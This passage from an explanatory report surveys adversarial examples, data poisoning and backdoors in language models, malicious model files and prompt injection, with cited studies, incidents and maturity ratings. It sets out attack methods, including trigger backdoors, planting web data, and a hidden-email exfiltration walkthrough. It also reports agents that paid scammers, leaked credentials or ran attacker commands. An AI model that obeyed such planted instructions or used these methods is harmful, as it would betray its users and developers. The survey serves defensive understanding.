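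These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the model's description of the altered picture with its description of the target picture, and counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its own attack succeeds only 3% to 15% of the time. Both papers test an older method, M-Attack, on GPT-5.4. Its average similarity is almost the same in both, at 0.26 and 0.27, but its success rate is 21.9% with the lower threshold and 0.3% with the higher one. The attack often pulls the description towards the target without producing a close match.

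Some of these attacks also work on finished products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary browser interfaces, describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works.

### Patches that disrupt robots

Some robots now run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers have disrupted these robots with printed patches, and the better experiments also test a random or plain patch to rule out the possibility that any unfamiliar patch would have the same effect. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a 25 cm patch under an object that a simulated robot had to handle. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a similar test on the robot model OpenVLA. The table gives the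 share of tasks completed.

| Robot model | No patch | Random or plain patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (Liu and colleagues) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM (Liu and colleagues) | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| OpenVLA (*Hidden in Plain Sight*) | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14% |

A random patch accounted for more than half of FastWAM's total fall, so reporting only the first and last columns would greatly exaggerate the effect of the attacker's calculations. The random patch did little harm to LaWAM, although Liu and colleagues had computed the optimised patch on FastWAM.

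Physical robots also fail under these attacks. The ball that Yang and colleagues designed reduced average success rates by 31.2% to 39.9% in simulation. They also tested it on a real two-armed robot and report a "sim-to-real transfer rate" of 81.4% to 82.2%, which suggests that most of the effect carried over. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a patch reduced a physical robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. That attack requires some inside information about the model. The study compared the results with those of an undisturbed robot, so part of the drop may have occurred because the patch was unfamiliar, not because it was adversarial.

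### Defences and their guarantees

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data and generates new ones as the model changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the error rate on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Researchers then developed iterated attacks that got past such defences. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a long cycle in which each defence responds to known attacks and the attacker needs only one that it doesn't cover. A fair test of a defence therefore needs an attacker who knows how it works.

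Certified robustness is an attempt to end the cycle with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's label. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the model label each copy, and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of copies with the most common label and p₂ the share with the runner-up, the guaranteed distance is

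r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. (In practice, researchers use cautious estimates of the two shares.) Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For the linear phishing detector described earlier, with σ = 0.25, about 78% of the noisy copies of the original page score above zero and 22% below, which gives r ≈ 0.19. The attacker's thousand changes of 0.01 amount to a distance of 0.32, so the attack lies outside the guarantee, as any successful attack must.

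The attacked page can also get a certificate, which then guarantees a wrong label. The page scores −0.4, so about 69% of its noisy copies are labeled legitimate, and r ≈ 0.13. This is Cullen and colleagues' main reason for arguing that certification does not yet imply security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label, but it doesn't show whether the current label is right or whether someone has tampered with the input. A useless model that gave every input the same label would get a certificate for every input. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where to search, and can lead a company to neglect other protection.

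The guarantee is still useful when the original input is clean and correctly labelled, because an attacker who stays within r will fail. But real attackers have little reason to stay within r. They can crop a logo or swap it for another, which changes many pixels by large amounts, and a certificate against tiny changes offers no protection against that.

### Crude and gradient-based evasion on the five levels

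Crude evasion, in which attackers alter inputs by guesswork or experience, is at level 4 based on the phishing pages alone. At least one case, the $77 million fraud against the Chinese tax office, is at level 5.

Gradient-based evasion, including attacks that estimate the gradient or transfer from a surrogate model, is at level 3. Researchers have fooled commercial cars and chatbots with it, but none of the studies above identifies a case of a real attacker using it. Such a case could have gone unrecognised, since investigators can't tell from a blurred logo how the attacker chose the blur.

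## Data poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, change its outputs on one subject, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning happens earlier than an attack with adversarial examples, which alters the input to a model that has already been trained.

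The 2008 attack by Nelson and colleagues degraded a spam filter so broadly that it became unusable. Poisoning could also target particular outputs, for example by making the filter pass every email that mentions one company. A filter with a backdoor would work normally until an email contained a trigger, such as a made-up word. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible triggers, including whole sentences, faint patterns in pictures and writing styles.

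General damage depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model does as poorly, on average, as if it were picking among 20 equally likely words. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

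Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 0.8, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to about a sixth. An attacker who can reach only a tiny share of the data therefore can't do much general damage. Backdoors don't follow this rule.

### How a model learns a trigger

In the linear spam filter from the opening section, the word weights of an email with "prize" and "click" add up to 3.5, above the threshold of 2.0. Suppose an attacker gets 50 emails into a training set of 100,000. Each contains "prize", "click" and the invented word "zorblat", and is labeled "legitimate".

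1. The filter scores these emails at 3.5, which contradicts their labels. Training changes the weights to reduce such errors.
2. A lower weight for "prize" would correct the 50 emails but let through thousands of ordinary spam messages, so that weight hardly moves.
3. "Zorblat" appears nowhere else, so lowering its weight corrects the 50 emails and causes no new errors. Over many rounds of training it falls to, say, −2.5.
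4. Any spam email that contains "zorblat" now scores 1.0 and gets through.

If the developer then tests the filter on 10,000 new emails, none of them will contain "zorblat", so the filter will score as well as a clean one. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't reveal the backdoor either.

A language model can learn a trigger in much the same way. It trains by predicting the next word, and in the poisoned documents only the trigger predicts the strange text that follows. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the association.

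### Getting data into the training set

For years, most poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could do it.

Many large image datasets of that time were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. If a website's owner let its domain name expire, anyone could buy the name and serve different pictures to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and, without serving any pictures, counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own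 copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it, which mislabelled the picture they had targeted in 60% of trials.

Their other method targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. The snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach an article, and insert false text just before. Volunteers would soon remove the text from Wikipedia, but it would remain in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring bans and limits on editing. They made no edits to test this. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain method, and found only a reseller showing adverts.

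The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a hash of each picture, a fingerprint that lets a downloader reject any file that has changed. Three later datasets came out without hashes. Checking hashes also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

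Wikipedia has also become a smaller target. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, report that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore studied whether an attacker could get into the archive by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of archived pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality text. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is then

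0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages. This may be too optimistic for the attacker, because some sites with comment sections block automated posting. Adverts don't work at all, since the crawler saves the page before they load.

Some opponents of AI are already trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds AI companies' crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a web archive. One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a published training set. Filters may not remove such material. In the paper's test of a public filtering process,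 93.6% of code from Poison Fountain passed, compared with 95.0% of real code, although about two-thirds of the Poison Fountain samples contained defects. The filters check that a sample looks like code but don't test whether it is correct. The paper did not link any model's mistakes to these documents, and a few hundred documents are a minute share of Common Crawl.

### The 250-document study

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor in a language model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest poisoning experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This one instead kept the number of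 poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text grew.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

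Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that this harmless behaviour is easy to measure as soon as the initial training ends. To reliably measure a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, researchers must first train the model further to write code. The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was visibly broken.

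The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the training text, at the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Documents that worked | Their share of the text |
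|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

An attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents for a larger model, and the larger training set offers more places to plant them. If the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data instead, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Nobody has established why the number barely changes. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution, and suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of training steps that include poisoned data.

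They found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning (the later training that turns a language model into an assistant), made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Its success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. However, the German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued to train the model on clean text alone.

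These results do not show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives realistic fine-tuning. Their main result was a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, and those models were far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data at all, rather than producing enough documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

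### Whether backdoors survive further training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. After this fine-tuning, the backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

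One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. After all the clean training, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% in the 4-billion model. The rare string worked on only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, respectively. Tests without a trigger gave almost no sign of the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

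These success rates depend on a generous measure. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one. If the command appeared in 8% of independent tries, the success rate would be 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that the measure is realistic because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times.

The attack also used a large amount of poison, about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each. They trained only one model with 2,500 poisoned documents and didn't test the file-path trigger on it. So the figure of 250 does not apply to this behaviour, at least in small models. The rise with model size is still concerning because the leading models have far more than 4 billion parameters.

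Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. A backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning still worked 80% of the time in the larger model and 74% in the smaller one.

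Clean fine-tuning seems to remove poisoning more easily when there is no trigger. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in the experiments by Hu and colleagues they kept more. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can overwrite a general preference, but almost never contains the trigger.

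Since a developer can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the agent can do. Requiring a person to approve risky commands works even if no one has found the trigger.

### Did a Russian network "groom" chatbots?

The best-known claim of real poisoning concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots it audited repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it has about 150 sites and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. People call the suspected tactic "LLM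 grooming".

NewsGuard's summary says that the network infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza (2025) reported instead that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". These are different claims. Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question, and the software adds the pages it finds to the model's input. This is retrieval. It doesn't change the model's parameters, and a false page stops having an effect once the search no longer returns it. Poisoning changes the parameters, so the falsehood can appear with no search at all and remain after the page is gone. A company can counter retrieval of false pages by blocking the sites today, while poisoning may require retraining. (Prompt injection through a retrieved page is a separate problem.)

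The evidence points mostly to retrieval. Nukta reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly as sources. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, describes a later, more transparent test. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two cities, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

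Three prompts concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. For five prompts from NewsGuard, 14 of 160 answers cited it, as did 20 of 160 answers to five prompts about obscure details found only in Pravda's stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations of Pravda on all kinds of subjects.

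They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study covered four chatbots on a single day, and Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers. The headline figures, 33% and 5%, come from different prompts and scoring methods, so the gap between them doesn't show that chatbots improved or that either count was wrong.

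Neither study could determine whether the network had poisoned any training data. A citation shows what a chatbot found through search, not what it was trained on, and a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can fill one on purpose. A better test would turn web search off and compare a model trained before the network's articles appeared with one trained afterwards. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, which is a plausible route into training data. The network's pages have demonstrably reached chatbots' answers through search, but the claim that it changed chatbots by flooding their training data is unproven.

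### Malicious model files

Many developers download other people's models from public collections such as Hugging Face and build on them, but the model files themselves can be dangerous.

When loading a model file runs malicious code, the cause is usually pickle, a format for saving data from Python programs. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an attacker can add instructions that run other code. As with an infected email attachment, the code runs as soon as the victim loads the file. The attacker doesn't need to know any machine learning, and the model may still work perfectly.

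Attackers have used this method outside the laboratory. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that investigators have identified many malicious repositories on Hugging Face. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites a 2024 news report of more than 100 malicious models there and a 2025 report of files that used a broken form of pickle to evade detection. These counts do not show how many people loaded the files or what they lost.

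Hugging Face now scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden instructions, but no list can anticipate every dangerous combination. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a safer way to load pickle files, and developers can avoid the malicious code these files may carry by using formats that store only numbers. None of these measures would detect a backdoor in the model's parameters, because such a backdoor consists of numbers rather than malicious code.

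### Poisoning on the five levels

Getting text into a dataset and changing a model with it need separate ratings, because the evidence for the first is much stronger.

| Variant | Level | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|
| Timing Wikipedia edits to enter a snapshot | 1 | A successful trial, for example on a private copy of the site |
| Buying expired domains to poison a dataset | 2 | A trial that changes a product in use |
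| Degrading a model, or steering its outputs on a subject, through training data | 2 | The same effect in a product in use |
| Planting a backdoor through training data | 2 | A backdoor that researchers plant in a product in use |
| Planting faulty text in public web archives | 4 | A measured loss traced to that text |
| Getting false pages into chatbots' answers through search (not poisoning) | 4 | A count of people misled and what it cost them |
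| Uploading malicious model files | 4 | A count of victims and their losses |

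## Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker gets text into a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or developer. Unlike data poisoning, which changes a model during training, it does not alter the model. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the discovery to May 2022, when a company called Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

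### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the model's interface. Suppose the developer of a shoe shop's chatbot has instructed it to discuss only shoes and never to reveal what the shop pays its suppliers. A visitor who gets the supplier prices by typing new instructions has carried out a direct injection.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file that someone else's assistant later reads. The attacker never uses the assistant's interface, and the victim may have asked only for a summary. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a site's owner, its contributors and outside adversaries can all plant such instructions on the web.

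A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own provider's rules. A visitor who gets the shoe shop's chatbot to write malicious code has jailbroken it, because the company that trained the model forbids this. A visitor who gets it to write a history essay has overridden only the shop's instructions, which is a direct injection but not a jailbreak. Many sources use the words more loosely. Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot. The difference matters for statistics, because a model's resistance to jailbreaks shows little about how it handles a planted email targeting the user.

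Some cases are harder to classify. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the malicious commands it quotes or read the text in its images. A user who wants a summary would welcome this instruction, but for a user who has asked an agent to copy out the screenshots, it is a mild injection.

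Defenders can also plant text for attackers' agents to read. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests in which deceptive prompts lured hostile agents towards decoys, cutting their success by up to 91%. This is also prompt injection, since the planted text works against the wishes of the intruder using the agent.

Some attacks on agents involve no injected text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one, found by the firm Manifold Security, in which any other browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail. Claude for Chrome started certain built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had clicked. This is an ordinary software flaw, and it would exist even if the model resisted every injection.

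### Why the model can't keep instructions and data apart

The application around a language model builds the model's input from the developer's instructions, the conversation with the user, and any web pages, emails or tool results the task calls for. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models therefore cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it.

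Applications label the parts of the sequence, and developers train models to follow the labels. But the labels are also tokens, and the model follows them because of a tendency learned in training, much like the weight a spam filter learns for the word "prize". No separate software stops the model from acting on an instruction in a part that shouldn't contain any.

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by inserting whatever a customer enters as their name into a ready-made SQL command. If a customer enters a name followed by a command to delete all orders, the database may run both the lookup and the deletion, because it receives a single string that doesn't mark which parts the programmer wrote.

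Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database determines the command's structure from that alone. It treats whatever fills the blank only as a name, so if a malicious customer enters a command, the database searches for a person with that text as their name.

This remedy doesn't carry over to language models because a database can look up a name without understanding it, while a model has to interpret an email to summarise it. The model uses the same processing to recognise that Tom wants to move a meeting and that another sentence asks for a file. Users also often want the model to act on what it reads. If Mara tells her assistant to "send Tom whatever he asks for", she has deliberately turned Tom's email into instructions. Even a perfect record of where each sentence came from would therefore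 not determine which ones the model should follow.

### From a hostile email to leaked data

Suppose Mara's employer gives her an assistant that can read her email, search her files and display summaries with pictures in them.

1. An attacker sends Mara what looks like a conference invitation. Below the visible text is a paragraph in white on a white background. It asks any AI assistant to find Mara's latest contract and put the price into the web address of a picture.
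2. Mara never opens the email. Later she asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The application joins the developer's instructions, Mara's request and the text of 30 emails into one sequence. The white paragraph is now as visible to the model as everything else.
4. The model issues a request to search Mara's files for the contract. The application runs the search, because Mara's assistant is allowed to search Mara's files, and adds the contract to the sequence.
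5. The model writes an accurate summary that includes a picture from the attacker's server. The picture's address contains the contract price.
6. Mara's screen loads the picture automatically. To do so, her computer sends the address to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads the price in the log.

Mara sees a normal summary. The attack can fail at step 4, because models don't follow every planted instruction, but the attacker loses little by trying again with different wording.

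### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

This theft is possible when a system can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta."

Removing any one of these three capabilities would have protected Mara's contract. An assistant that could see only a public events calendar would have had nothing to steal. One that read only her own notes would never have received the attacker's paragraph. One that could neither send messages nor load outside images could not have leaked the price.

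A single tool can meet several of the three conditions, which makes it easy to miss that a product meets all of them. An email account holds private data, accepts text from anyone and sends messages. A web browser reads strangers' pages and also sends data out, because each request transmits a web address, which can contain data. An agent with "read-only" web access may therefore still be able to leak private data.

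Stealing data requires all three conditions, but other serious harm can require fewer. An agent that can make payments can lose money without seeing any private files, and an agent that can delete files can destroy them without any way to communicate with the attacker. In these cases, untrusted content and the ability to take one harmful action are enough.

### Researchers' attacks on products

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which researchers at the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. One crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak data without the user clicking on anything. Rijo calls it the "first industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection and gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10, which describes how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had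 been affected.

EchoLeak was one of many such flaws. In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published one report a day on injection flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ten products or product families that Rehberger had covered by mid-August, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules.

Such attacks still worked a year later. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got six AI browsers and browser plugins to copy a user's login credentials and send them to an attacker. The six included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. LayerX built a web page with a game that rewarded wrong answers, and the agents then treated the theft as another move in the game. The attack has elements of jailbreaking, because it loosened the model's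 safety rules, and of injection, because it came from a stranger's page and the user was a victim who took no part in it.

The stolen credentials were a harmless test file. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on each product, but it doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The companies' responses are more worrying. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies didn't reply.

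In August 2026, researchers demonstrated thefts through two more assistants. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that one attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password, and another made xAI's Grok leak users' chats and personal information. The Grok attack still worked in August, two months after the researchers warned about it.

### What people have planted on the web

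To find out whether real attackers use prompt injection, Google searched Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2–3 billion pages. Google looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and then had people check the results. Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were largely pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete the files on a user's computer, though Google thought these were unlikely to work.

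Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not publish the totals, so the rise could have been from only 25 pages to 33, for example. The search excluded most social media and could miss unusual wording, so it may have overlooked the more skilful attackers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published evidence of injections on live websites in the same week.

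Unit 42 found more determined attempts. In December 2025 it reported that a scam page selling "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer. It also found hidden text meant to make agents buy a subscription or delete a database, and rated the deletion attempt "critical". These ratings reflect what the attacker wanted, so a page can be rated "critical" even if no agent that reads it has access to a database.

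#### Payment scams aimed at agents

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In one, a website posed as documentation for programming software. Hidden text told AI agents to buy a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency, to resolve an error. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. The other campaign tried to make AI systems recommend a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

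Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the fake documentation with 26 language models. Four of the models made the payment. The fake DeBank site fooled no model that could also see the real one, but two models each made a mistake under less favourable conditions. The results came from a sandbox with no real money, although Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact".

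Nobody has shown that a real user's agent paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. That doesn't rule out losses, because card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet. Despite the lack of proof, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses".

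The small price may be deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects it keeps payments below agents' spending limits and avoids fraud alerts. At that price, the scammer needs 334 paying agents to take in $1,000.

#### Tools for sale

Criminals have also started selling tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes four kinds advertised on closed forums. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant may read it without the victim doing anything.

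An advertisement shows that the seller expects buyers, but it is not evidence that the product works. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text hidden in one of the PDF files. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) notes that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well, which fits the argument that attackers prefer simple and profitable methods. In *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026), Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron adds that most reporting on prompt injection has come from research and speculation.

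#### Ordinary companies do it too

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were planting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Their websites had a "Summarize with AI" button whose link opened the visitor's assistant with a prepared request. The request asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. These prompts share features of direct and indirect injection, because they arrive as the user's own message although someone else wrote them. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many people received worse advice as a result.

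In the newest case, a developer who used Alibaba's cloud service through an AI agent started getting errors that contained instructions for the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The agent was told to send back the computer's login name and IP address, the agent's operating instructions and other details that the developer's queries didn't require. On 2 December 2026, Alibaba said that this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such prompts.

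The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent complied. One other user tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. The case still matters when deciding what counts as untrusted content, because the instructions came from a service the user had chosen, over a connection with a valid security certificate.

#### An attack through a coding tool

The clearest case of a real intrusion is from February 2026. Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used an agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could file in its public code repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use text in a report's title to take over this agent and eventually expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Days after he made this public, somebody used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent,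 on users' computers. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Khan concluded that the intruder had found his test of the attack and reused it.

A download doesn't necessarily mean someone was harmed, because automated systems also download software and OpenClaw isn't itself malicious. Nobody has published a figure for losses. But the intruder could have put any code in that release, and anyone could have submitted the sentence that started the attack.

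*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), published by Darktrace, which sells protection against prompt injection, put the number of confirmed victims at only "a handful" in May 2026. The true number could be much higher, because victims may not know about a theft that leaves a normal-looking summary behind.

### Prompt injection on the five levels

As with poisoning, planting the text and getting a result from it need separate ratings.

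| Variant | Level | What the next level would require |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an agent to pay a scammer through hidden website text | 2 | The same result with a payment product that customers use |
| Stealing data through an assistant or AI browser | 3 | Traces of a real attacker doing so |
| Planting text meant to steer agents' payments or recommendations | 4 | A measured loss traced to that text |
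| Taking over a software project's agent to release altered software | 4 | A count of what users lost |

### Making the model resist

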